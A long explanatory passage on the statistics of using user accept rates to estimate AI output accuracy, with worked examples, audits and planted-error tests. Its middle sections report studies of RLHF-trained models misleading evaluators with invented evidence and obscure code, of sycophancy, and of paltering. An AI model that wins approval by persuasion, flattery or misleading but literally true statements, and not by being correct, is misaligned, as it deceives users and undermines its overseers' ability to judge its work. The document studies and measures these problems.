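Users can accept an AI assistant's answer without examining it, which changes the added term. In the earlier model of accepts, users check a share $e$ of outputs and accept a share $u$ of the rest, and they accept the right and wrong outputs they have checked at rates $h$ and $m$. The slope $\alpha$ is $e(h-m)$ for search and assistants alike, but $\beta$ differs:

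$$\beta_{\text{search}} = em, \qquad \beta_{\text{assistant}} = (1-e)u + em.$$

When users pay less attention, $\beta$ shrinks towards zero in search and grows towards $u$ in an assistant. In the next table, 70% of the outputs are right, $h$ and $u$ are 0.9, and $m$ is 0.1.

| Share examined ($e$) | $\alpha$ | $\beta$, search | Click rate | $\beta$, assistant | Accept rate | Accept rate divided by $e$ |
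|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.066 | 0.82 | 0.876 | 8.76 |

For search, dividing the click rate by $e$ gives 0.66 in every row, which is the rate we would see if everyone looked. For the assistant, it gives impossible acceptance rates of 156% and 876%, because IPS scales up a rate that is already too high.

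The affine correction recovers the true 70% in every row. In the second row, for example, it gives $(0.78 - 0.5)/0.4 = 0.7$. But the correction requires knowing $\beta$, and in the last row $\beta$ makes up almost all of the accept rate. An error of one percentage point in $\beta$ there would change the estimate by 12.5 points.

Trust probably makes this worse. In the Google data, users were most likely to click an irrelevant result when it was near the top. An assistant that gives one answer has no lower ranks, so every answer is presented as the system's top choice.

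An assistant's log also contains much less variation than a search engine's, because the same answer seldom appears twice and the format is usually fixed. The developer then has one accept rate and five unknowns: the share of right answers, $e$, $u$, $h$ and $m$. A search result that has only ever appeared at rank 3 presents a similar problem, but it can at least be compared with its neighbours.

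Methods that exploit natural variation don't help much either. Looking for clusters of accept rates could work for a stored answer that thousands of customers receive, but not for an answer that only one person reads. Comparing similar answers in different formats could work if the formats varied for reasons unrelated to the answers. But if a chatbot collapses every long answer and displays every short one in full, there are no similar answers to compare across the two formats.

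Products can also introduce confounding themselves. Suppose an assistant attaches a warning to answers with low confidence scores, and users accept these answers less often. The warning may have made users more careful, or the answers may be worse. If the log omits those scores, the developer can't separate the two explanations.

### What randomising the presentation can supply

A developer can create some of the missing variation on purpose. Suppose a coding tool chooses at random whether to display a proposed change in full or collapsed behind a button. Users check 75% of the changes in full view and 25% of the collapsed ones, and accept 72% and 84% of them. (These are the accept rates from the first example, with 70% of outputs correct.) If the format affects only whether people check, the accept rate is a straight-line function of $e$:

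$$a(e) = (1-e)u + e\left[hp + m(1-p)\right],$$

where $p$ is the share of right outputs. Each extra 50 percentage points of checking lowers the accept rate by 12 points. Extending the line in both directions gives an accept rate of 90% if nobody checked and 66% if everybody did.

So the experiment can remove the accepts that come from not looking, a problem search engines don't have. But the 66% accept rate among people who checked doesn't show how many outputs were right. Perhaps 70% were right, and these people accepted 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Or perhaps only 40% were right, and they accepted 90% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. Both cases give 66%, and they predict identical accept rates in each format, so more users or more formats of this kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

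Even the 66% depends on knowing $e$, which a log of opened files only approximates. The format may also affect more than attention, since a collapsed change might look routine and make users more willing to accept it unread. If the developer can't measure checking at all, they learn only from the experiment that collapsing a change raises its accept rate by 12 percentage points. That is still useful for comparing two models whose outputs appeared in different formats.

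Randomising the order of two drafts has similar limits. Suppose users choose model A's draft 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If each order is equally common, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the advantage of coming first cancels out. The developer learns that users prefer A's drafts, but both drafts could be wrong.

Randomising which of two models answers, while keeping the format the same, removes differences in who asked and how the answer looked. The models can still differ in how convincing their mistakes are. To turn an accept rate into a share of right answers, the developer also has to know how often people accept wrong answers, which requires some answers whose correctness is already known.

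## How persuasive wrong answers raise the signal

How often people accept wrong answers depends partly on how convincing the answers are. If a new version of a model writes more convincingly, users may accept more of its mistakes, which would raise the accept rate even if the model is no more accurate.

In the first example, 70% of outputs are correct and users check 75% of all outputs, so $s = 0.9$, $f = 0.3$ and the accept rate is 72%. Now suppose a more polished style leads users to check only 50%. They still accept 90% of correct outputs, because in this example they accept unchecked outputs as readily as correct ones they have checked. But $f$ rises to 0.5, as it did when users checked only the wrong outputs less often, and the accept rate rises to 78%. A developer who still assumed $f = 0.3$ would estimate that 80% of outputs were correct.

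In fact, accuracy is still 70%, and the proportion of accepted outputs that are wrong has grown from 12.5% to 19.2%. The new style could even hide a decline, because with these rates accuracy could drop to 55% before the accept rate fell back to 72%.

### Checking less, or checking and being convinced

Users can also check as much as before and be fooled more often. If they still check 75% of outputs but accept 37% instead of 10% of the wrong ones they check, $f$ is again 0.5.

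| | Share checked | Wrong outputs accepted after checking | $f$ | Accept rate | Accept rate if everyone checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original style | 75% | 10% | 0.3 | 72% | 66% |
| Users check less | 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 78% | 66% |
| Users check but are convinced | 75% | 37% | 0.5 | 78% | 74% |

The last two rows have the same accept rate but need different remedies. If users have stopped checking, the log may show fewer clicks and shorter visits, and a product can prompt them to open the sources or read the whole change. If users check and are convinced by a wrong answer, the log looks normal, and more checking of the same kind would still let through 37% of the mistakes.

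Users often do little checking. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4.0, even for systems with less accurate references. The study doesn't show that persuasive writing caused the lack of checking. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment that comes closer to showing this, in which people answering medical questions with access to an AI checked facts significantly less than people without it, and did worse.

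### Training a model to win approval

The best-known evidence for the second route comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Usually a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

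The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, recruited online, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own tests if they wished. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

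| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval, points | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. (The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in false positives are percentage points, from the first and last rows.)

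The evaluators put as much effort into checking the models' work after training as before. On the questions they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's own tests found errors only in the earlier model's program.

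If half of all programs were correct and users accepted 90% of those (both numbers are invented), the measured rise in the false-accept rate $f$ would raise the accept rate from about 60% to 69%. A developer who didn't know that $f$ had changed would conclude that accuracy had risen from 50% to 65%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF produced these results. They examined the code and found that, in the question task, the reward model didn't receive the passage, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which in roughly 86 to 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. It could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In the programming task, the code cut off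 about 35% of the prompts and limited outputs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three experiments, the question task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. They then shortened the stories again but kept the other changes. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the difference, and the newer model or the new prompts explain some of it.

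According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team answered that the restrictions were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full story either. The critics reply that those judges had other ways to test an argument, and that Wen's paper never mentions the restrictions. They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, which they call clearly true in theory, and say it has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that we can tell from this experiment how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, which uses ratings from paid annotators.

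The criticism seems sound about training, so the original numbers can't be taken as typical of RLHF. It weakens the finding about people less, because evaluators who tried just as hard still approved many more of the models' mistakes, however the models came to write as they did. The rerun had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show how often people would have accepted the 28% of answers that were still wrong. The programming result is probably the more reliable of the two because the truncation there was much milder, but nobody has repeated it with the problems fixed.

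*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern after RLHF. The evaluator gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Checking individual facts is a poor defence against paltering because each statement is accurate.

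### Length, explanations and sources

Experiments that vary one feature at a time can separate the effect of presentation from that of training. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one, or no reasoning.

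Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning (guessing would give 0.5). The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are all old now, and most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. Newer models might write more useful explanations, but a reader without that knowledge would still have trouble recognising a bad one.

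A small study found the same pattern in a different task. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer related questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its first answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* compared how explanations and sources affect people's agreement with a model's answers. Without either, its 308 participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. The next table adds the results for the other formats. Half of the answers in each format were correct, so overall agreement is the average of the first two columns.

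| Shown with the answer | Agreed, answer correct | Agreed, answer wrong | Gap, points | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 72.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 80.5% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 70.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 78.4% |

A developer who chose the format with the highest accept rate would choose explanations alone, where people agreed with wrong answers more often than correct ones. Agreement was lowest with sources alone, but it indicated correctness better there than in any other format. The questions were deliberately hard, so the gaps would probably be larger on easier ones, but the example shows that the best format for accuracy can have the lowest accept rate.

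Explanations also reduced retries. Without an explanation or sources, people said they would ask a follow-up question after 71.4% of correct answers and 65.3% of wrong ones. With an explanation, the figures fell to 28.2% and 27.6%. A developer who treated retries as complaints would see complaints drop by more than half, although the answers were the same. With sources alone, people intended to follow up on 34.4% of correct answers and 47.1% of wrong ones, so a retry was some evidence of an error.

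Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When people did click, they agreed with 81.7% of correct answers and 63.0% of wrong ones, a gap of almost 19 points. When they didn't, they agreed with 74.8% of correct answers and 75.8% of wrong ones, so their agreement didn't indicate whether an answer was correct. The formula $s - f = e(h-m)$ predicts this pattern, though people who click on sources may also be more careful in other ways.

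Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one case, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Three explanations are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the difference fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that more consistent arguments made wrong answers more convincing. A model that stops contradicting itself will get more accepts, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

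### Confident and friendly wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the answer sounded by starting explanations with words such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of how likely the model was to be right. People's confidence followed the wording closely for all three models. Wen and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which people likewise approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy.

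The wording could have been useful if it had reflected how likely each answer was to be right. In this study, the probabilities the models assigned to their possible answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' usual explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. When the researchers selected cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, people became better at telling right from wrong. So confident language raises the false-accept rate mainly when a model uses it regardless of how likely its answer is to be right.

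Judging the model more accurately did not improve participants' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The models answered about half of all questions correctly, so an override was modest evidence of an error. Agreement was very weak evidence that the model was right, raising the chance from about 50% to about 52%.

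A friendly tone can have a similar effect. *The Decision to Verify* gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was either warm or neutral and was wrong half the time. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the wrong one was the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

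Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the answer. Some always checked and others never did. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Warmth therefore seems to have increased agreement without reducing checking much, so a count of page visits would not have revealed its effect. It may have made people more willing to accept answers they hadn't checked, or swayed those who had checked.

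People may accept some AI answers simply because an answer is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used questions that its language model almost always got wrong. Access to the model's advice still made people less willing to say that they didn't know, even when they were paid for accuracy. Sensible trust in a usually reliable adviser can't explain this result. Some accepts probably come from people who had no opinion before they saw the AI's answer.

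Asking users how sure they are does not reliably find these cases. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using retrieved text or a model's explanations had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in their wrong judgements.

### Agreement with the user

Users often state a view and ask an AI about it. An answer that agrees is pleasant to read and gives the user no new reason to check it. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users sycophancy.

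Suppose users are right about 70% of the claims they ask about, and that they accept 90% of answers that agree with them and 50% of those that don't (all invented numbers). An assistant that always agrees is correct 70% of the time and has an accept rate of 90%. One that is always correct disagrees 30% of the time, so its accept rate is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 78\%$, which is 12 percentage points lower.

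Recent experiments support the idea that people reward agreement, within limits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than others, and rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. If they did return, a company would see the visits in its logs as a sign of success.

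In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested several versions of GPT-5.4-mini, created through instructions, on benchmarks and with people. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were made sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%.

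About 400 people then used the assistants to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, or to get feedback on emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. It had no detectable effect on the quality of their emails. The instructions behind that version also made it much more accurate under pressure, so satisfaction ratings would mislead a developer who used them to choose between versions. The tasks had no single right answer, so the study doesn't show people approving false statements.

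The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. That may be because the ordinary model was already quite agreeable. It sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version. People may also dislike obvious flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested responses ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic and found that perceived warmth generally peaked at moderate support and then declined.

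Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared an overly agreeable assistant to a "yes man" and trusted it less. Others took its agreement as genuine support for their ideas, especially when the tone was neutral. Agreement is therefore most likely to inflate an accept rate when it doesn't look like flattery, such as when the assistant soberly explains why a user's mistaken plan is reasonable.

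### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

These experiments were short, and few participants had anything at stake. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied real use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They called a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might agree with a user's theory that people are persecuting them, call the user's partner "toxic", or write a message to an ex-partner that the user sends unchanged.

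The main analysis covered 1.5 million conversations and found that Claude's potential to distort beliefs was severe in about one in 1,300. The finding on ratings comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions, collected between late 2024 and late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. An AI classifier labelled these conversations, and the researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample.

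| What the conversation risked distorting | Thumbs-up rate where there was moderate or severe risk | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs that the harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users tended to approve of the risky conversations at first. They were much less positive once they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements, but those who had apparently come to believe something false continued to rate the conversations highly.

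Part of the reversal may come from the method. The classifier often identified harm to values or actions from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. It would have missed someone who sent a message and was unhappy about it but didn't say so. It identified false beliefs from statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which are likely to come with a good rating. The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

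The difference still makes sense, because an ill-judged message to an ex-partner may get an angry reply within the hour, while a person who accepts a false theory may never meet anything that corrects it. As with code that stays in a project, measuring the reaction later helps only if the user can see the mistake's consequences.

Such conversations are uncommon, so they would have little effect on a company's overall rating, but they could matter more in particular areas. According to Anthropic, about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle in the main sample had some disempowering potential, compared with almost none of those about software. A comparison of two models on relationship advice could therefore favour the more sycophantic one.

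Thumbs ratings come only from people who chose to click a button. Anthropic warns that these people may not be typical and probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences. The ratings are an imperfect proxy for silent accepts in personal conversations, but nobody has measured a closer one at this scale. Silent accepts may be even less sensitive to harm. A user who regrets sending a message can return and click thumbs down, but a log that counted the sent message as an accept would still record it as a success.

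## Checking the signal against known answers

To measure how often users accept wrong answers, a developer needs users' reactions to outputs that someone has independently judged right or wrong.

### The audit

1. Decide in advance what counts as an accept, including how long to wait for one and how to treat outputs that get no reaction.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs, whatever users did with them.
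3. Judge each output by tests, experts or later outcomes, and hide the user's reaction from whoever does the judging.
4. Estimate $s$ and $f$ from the judgements and reactions, separately for each type of task, level of user expertise and model version.
5. Repeat the audit after every change to the model or the interface.

It is easy to get the second step wrong by inspecting only merged code. Doctors make the same mistake when they confirm a disease only in people who have tested positive, which Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, notes is the usual practice. Suppose users accepted 315 of 350 correct outputs and 75 of 150 wrong ones. A developer who labelled only the 390 accepted outputs would find that 81% were correct, but could not calculate $s$ or $f$, because both also depend on the outputs that users rejected.

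Hiding users' reactions from judges matters because a judge who knows that a user merged the code may assume it works. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos, shows how large such an effect might be. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. On a five-point scale, the AI's scores differed from these by 0.55 points on average, but by 0.85 from the consensus of 12 experts who hadn't seen its output. Some of that gap may instead come from the researcher correcting the experts' mistakes. In a video on cell division, all 12 missed an error about when DNA replicates, which the AI had caught. Experts therefore need to know the specific subject. Tests similarly miss errors in whatever they don't cover.

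The rates also differ between kinds of accept, even for the same person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so awareness of the risks is not a good substitute for measuring $f$.

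An average across all users becomes inaccurate when the mix of users changes. Suppose experts accept 20% of wrong outputs and novices accept 80%. With equal numbers of each, $f = 0.5$, but if novices grow to 80% of users, $f$ rises to 0.68. If 70% of outputs are correct and users accept 90% of those ($s = 0.9$), the accept rate becomes 83.4%. A developer who still assumed $f = 0.5$ would then estimate that 83.5% of outputs were correct.

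Dividing the sample into many groups makes the estimate for each group less precise. With 150 wrong outputs, the standard error of $f$ is about 0.04. Splitting them equally among ten groups raises it to 0.13 in each. Choosing two or three divisions that are likely to matter is usually better.

Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can be worse than making no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, using an AI judge in place of users. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much better at recognising Qwen's mistakes than Gemma's (the gap between $s$ and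 $f$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma), and the correction magnified the difference.

The shared correction can be wrong even when the two gaps appear similar. On mathematics questions, the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant, but the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the models were almost exactly level.

### Planted errors

A very accurate model makes few mistakes, so a random sample may contain too few to estimate $f$. If 95% of outputs are correct, a sample of 500 labeled outputs will include only about 25 wrong ones. A developer can get more wrong outputs by planting errors, which means changing a correct output in a known way and recording whether anyone notices, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

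Dong and colleagues did this with the scores for teaching videos. They changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points and kept the 26 changes that viewers could check from the video alone. They warned the 12 experts that the assistant could be wrong, but did not say that anyone had altered its scores. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. If we count everything else as an accept, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.56$. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

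The experts could also revise their earlier ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it showed a planted error. From a log of revisions alone, they would have seemed hardly able to tell the difference.

Planted errors can also show why people miss mistakes, if the tool records what they looked at. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure from a company's accounts. When it could look up only one line of the accounts, it caught a third of the errors. In one comparison, the reviewer fixed the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it, so the misses came from not looking up such a line. The paper doesn't claim that people behave the same way, but a similar test with people could separate how often they check ($e$) from how well they judge what they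 check ($h-m$).

The main weakness of testing with planted errors is that they may not resemble real ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would have made the reviewers look better, and Litvak says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

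Suppose users accept half of a model's real mistakes but only 20% of the planted ones, because the planted ones are clumsier. With $s = 0.9$ and an accept rate of 78%, using $f = 0.2$ would put the share of correct answers at 83% instead of 70%. It is better to plant mistakes that earlier audits found in the model's own answers, since these are as persuasive as its other mistakes.

Planting errors also measures only $f$. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI tool for finding mistakes in research papers and planted 90 errors to measure how many the tool missed. To measure its false alarms, people had to check 316 problems it had reported in unaltered papers.

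Planting errors in a live product is ethically problematic because users may act on them. A wrong dose or a security hole could do harm before anyone reveals the test, and even a harmless error wastes the user's time. Planted errors therefore belong mainly in studies with people who have agreed to take part, using copies of real tasks. If a company uses them in a live product, users should have consented, the error should be unable to take effect, and the product should reveal it immediately after the user reacts. However, people who know that some outputs contain planted errors will probably check more carefully than usual, which lowers the measured $f$.

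### Delayed outcomes

Some outputs eventually prove right or wrong without an audit, as when a forecast comes true or a bug fix fails to stop the crashes. These outcomes take little work to collect and reflect what users need, but they may arrive after the company has replaced the model.

Outcomes are also usually available only for outputs that somebody used. If a programmer rejects a bug fix, nobody finds out whether it would have stopped the crashes. From these outcomes alone, a developer can tell how many accepted outputs were wrong, but can't calculate $s$ or $f$. Running a random sample of rejected fixes in a test environment can supply some of the missing outcomes. Rarely used code also needs its own tests, because its errors may never show up in use.

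Waiting for outcomes is acceptable only while nobody knows that the output is wrong. Once an auditor finds a dangerous error, the company has to tell the user, even though it then can't learn whether the user would have noticed the error without being told.

### A worked example

Take the 500 randomly chosen outputs from the start of this section. Of the 350 correct ones, users accepted 315, so $s = 315/350 = 0.9$. Of the 150 wrong ones they accepted 75, so $f = 0.5$. The developer also has a separate log of 10,000 unlabelled outputs, of which users accepted 78%. The accept-rate equation gives

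$$p = \frac{0.78 - 0.5}{0.9 - 0.5} = 0.70.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again. As Edwards and colleagues explain, the uncertainty has three sources, which are the accept rate in the log and the estimates of $s$ and $f$. If $N$ is the size of the log and the labelled sample has $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong outputs, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{N} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}\right].$$

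The three terms in the brackets are 0.000017, 0.000126 and 0.000150. Dividing their sum by $0.4^2$ gives 0.00183, and the square root of that is a standard error of 0.043.

The developer could have estimated accuracy without the log. In the labelled sample, 350 of 500 outputs, or 70%, were correct, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500} = 0.020$. The estimate from 10,000 accepts, which was calibrated with those same labels, is only half as precise.

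This happens because the Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate $s$ and $f$, and ignores how many of the labelled outputs were correct. Ignoring that share wastes information when the labels are a random sample of the outputs in question, but helps when they aren't, for example when half of the labelled outputs contain planted errors. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this with an AI judge, on data where about 51% of outputs were good. When 30% or 70% of the labelled outputs were good, the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed within about one point of the truth on average, while the paper's own method was off by 14 points. The correction does assume that $s$ and $f$ are the same in the labelled set and the log.

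### Adding the log to the labels

When the labels are a random sample, a better method starts from them and uses the log to make a small adjustment. Statisticians call the log a control variate here, and the method is known as prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(a_{\text{log}} - a_{\text{lab}}),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the share of labelled outputs that are correct, $a_{\text{log}}$ and $a_{\text{lab}}$ are the accept rates in the log and the labelled sample, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. If users accepted 80% of outputs in the log but only 78% in the labelled sample, the labelled sample probably contains slightly too many wrong outputs by chance, so the estimate should be a little higher than 70%.

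*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows how to choose the best $\lambda$ from the data. The best $\lambda$ is the covariance between being correct and being accepted, divided by $(1 + n/N)$ times the variance of accepts, where $n$ is the number of labels. The covariance is $p(1-p)(s-f) = 0.21 \times 0.4 = 0.084$, and the variance of accepts is $0.78 \times 0.22 = 0.1716$, so $\lambda = 0.084/(1.05 \times 0.1716) = 0.47$. If the accept rate in the log were 80%, this $\lambda$ would raise the estimate to 70.9%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction would raise it to 75%.

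With this $\lambda$, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{0.084^2}{0.21 \times 0.1716} = 0.196,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being correct and being accepted. This gives $0.00042 \times (1 - 0.196 \times 0.952) = 0.000342$, a standard error of 0.018. Reaching the same precision with labels alone would take $0.21/0.000342 \approx 615$ of them, so the 10,000 unlabelled reactions are worth about 115 labels.

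A bigger log would hardly help, because as $N$ grows, $N/(n+N)$ approaches 1 and the log's value approaches 122 labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the rule of thumb that a large log reduces the number of labels needed by a share of about $\rho^2$ (here 20%). They add that no other unbiased method using only the labels and the reactions can do better in large samples. The next table repeats the calculation for different values of $f$, always with 500 labels, 70% of outputs correct and $s = 0.9$.

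| $f$ | Standard error, Rogan-Gladen | Standard error, labels plus log | Labels that 10,000 reactions are worth | Labels that unlimited reactions are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 664 | 747 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 278 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.018 | 115 | 122 |
| 0.7 | 0.081 | 0.020 | 32 | 33 |

If users accept 70% of wrong outputs, a developer would gain more from labelling 40 extra outputs than from logging any number of user reactions. Lowering the share of wrong outputs that users accept ($f$) from 0.5 to 0.3, perhaps by making outputs easier to check, would more than double the value of the log.

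How often reactions match the truth is a poor guide to this value. In the example, users' reactions match the truth 78% of the time. But users who accepted everything would match it 70% of the time, and their reactions would be worthless as evidence. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a measure that matches the truth in 95% of cases can still misstate accuracy by five points in either direction. They also show that using an AI judge no more accurate than the model it grades can help at best as much as doubling the number of labels. This limit doesn't directly apply to users, who can often test code they couldn't have written.

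*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that prediction-powered inference remains right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the reactions are badly biased. The original version, which set $\lambda$ to 1, would have a standard error of 0.021 in the example, slightly higher than with the labels alone. Choosing $\lambda$ from the data avoids this loss of precision in large samples, but the choice is unreliable with few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that the log helps only if the correlation exceeds $(n/2-2)^{-1/2}$. With $f = 0.7$, the correlation is 0.25, so the estimate for a group with fewer than about 36 labels is better without the log.

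The method assumes that the labels and the log come from the same population. Suppose the developer labels outputs in January, and in March a new layout raises the accept rate to 84% while accuracy stays at 70%. Combining the January labels with the March log would give an accuracy estimate of 72.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with the old $s$ and $f$, would give 85%.

The two methods also differ in practice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often people preferred one chatbot to another from between 414 and 494 comparisons, using human verdicts on 10% of them and an AI judge's verdicts on the rest. The 90% confidence intervals were about 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which covers nearly every possible answer.

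### How much evidence each use needs

Raw user reactions are good enough for an alarm. With 10,000 outputs a day, accept rates on two days typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points by chance, so a fall of two points would stand out. Accept rates also vary between weekdays and weekends, so each day should be compared with the same day in earlier weeks. A worse model and a broken button can set off the same alarm, and it may not go off if a model becomes less accurate and more persuasive at the same time.

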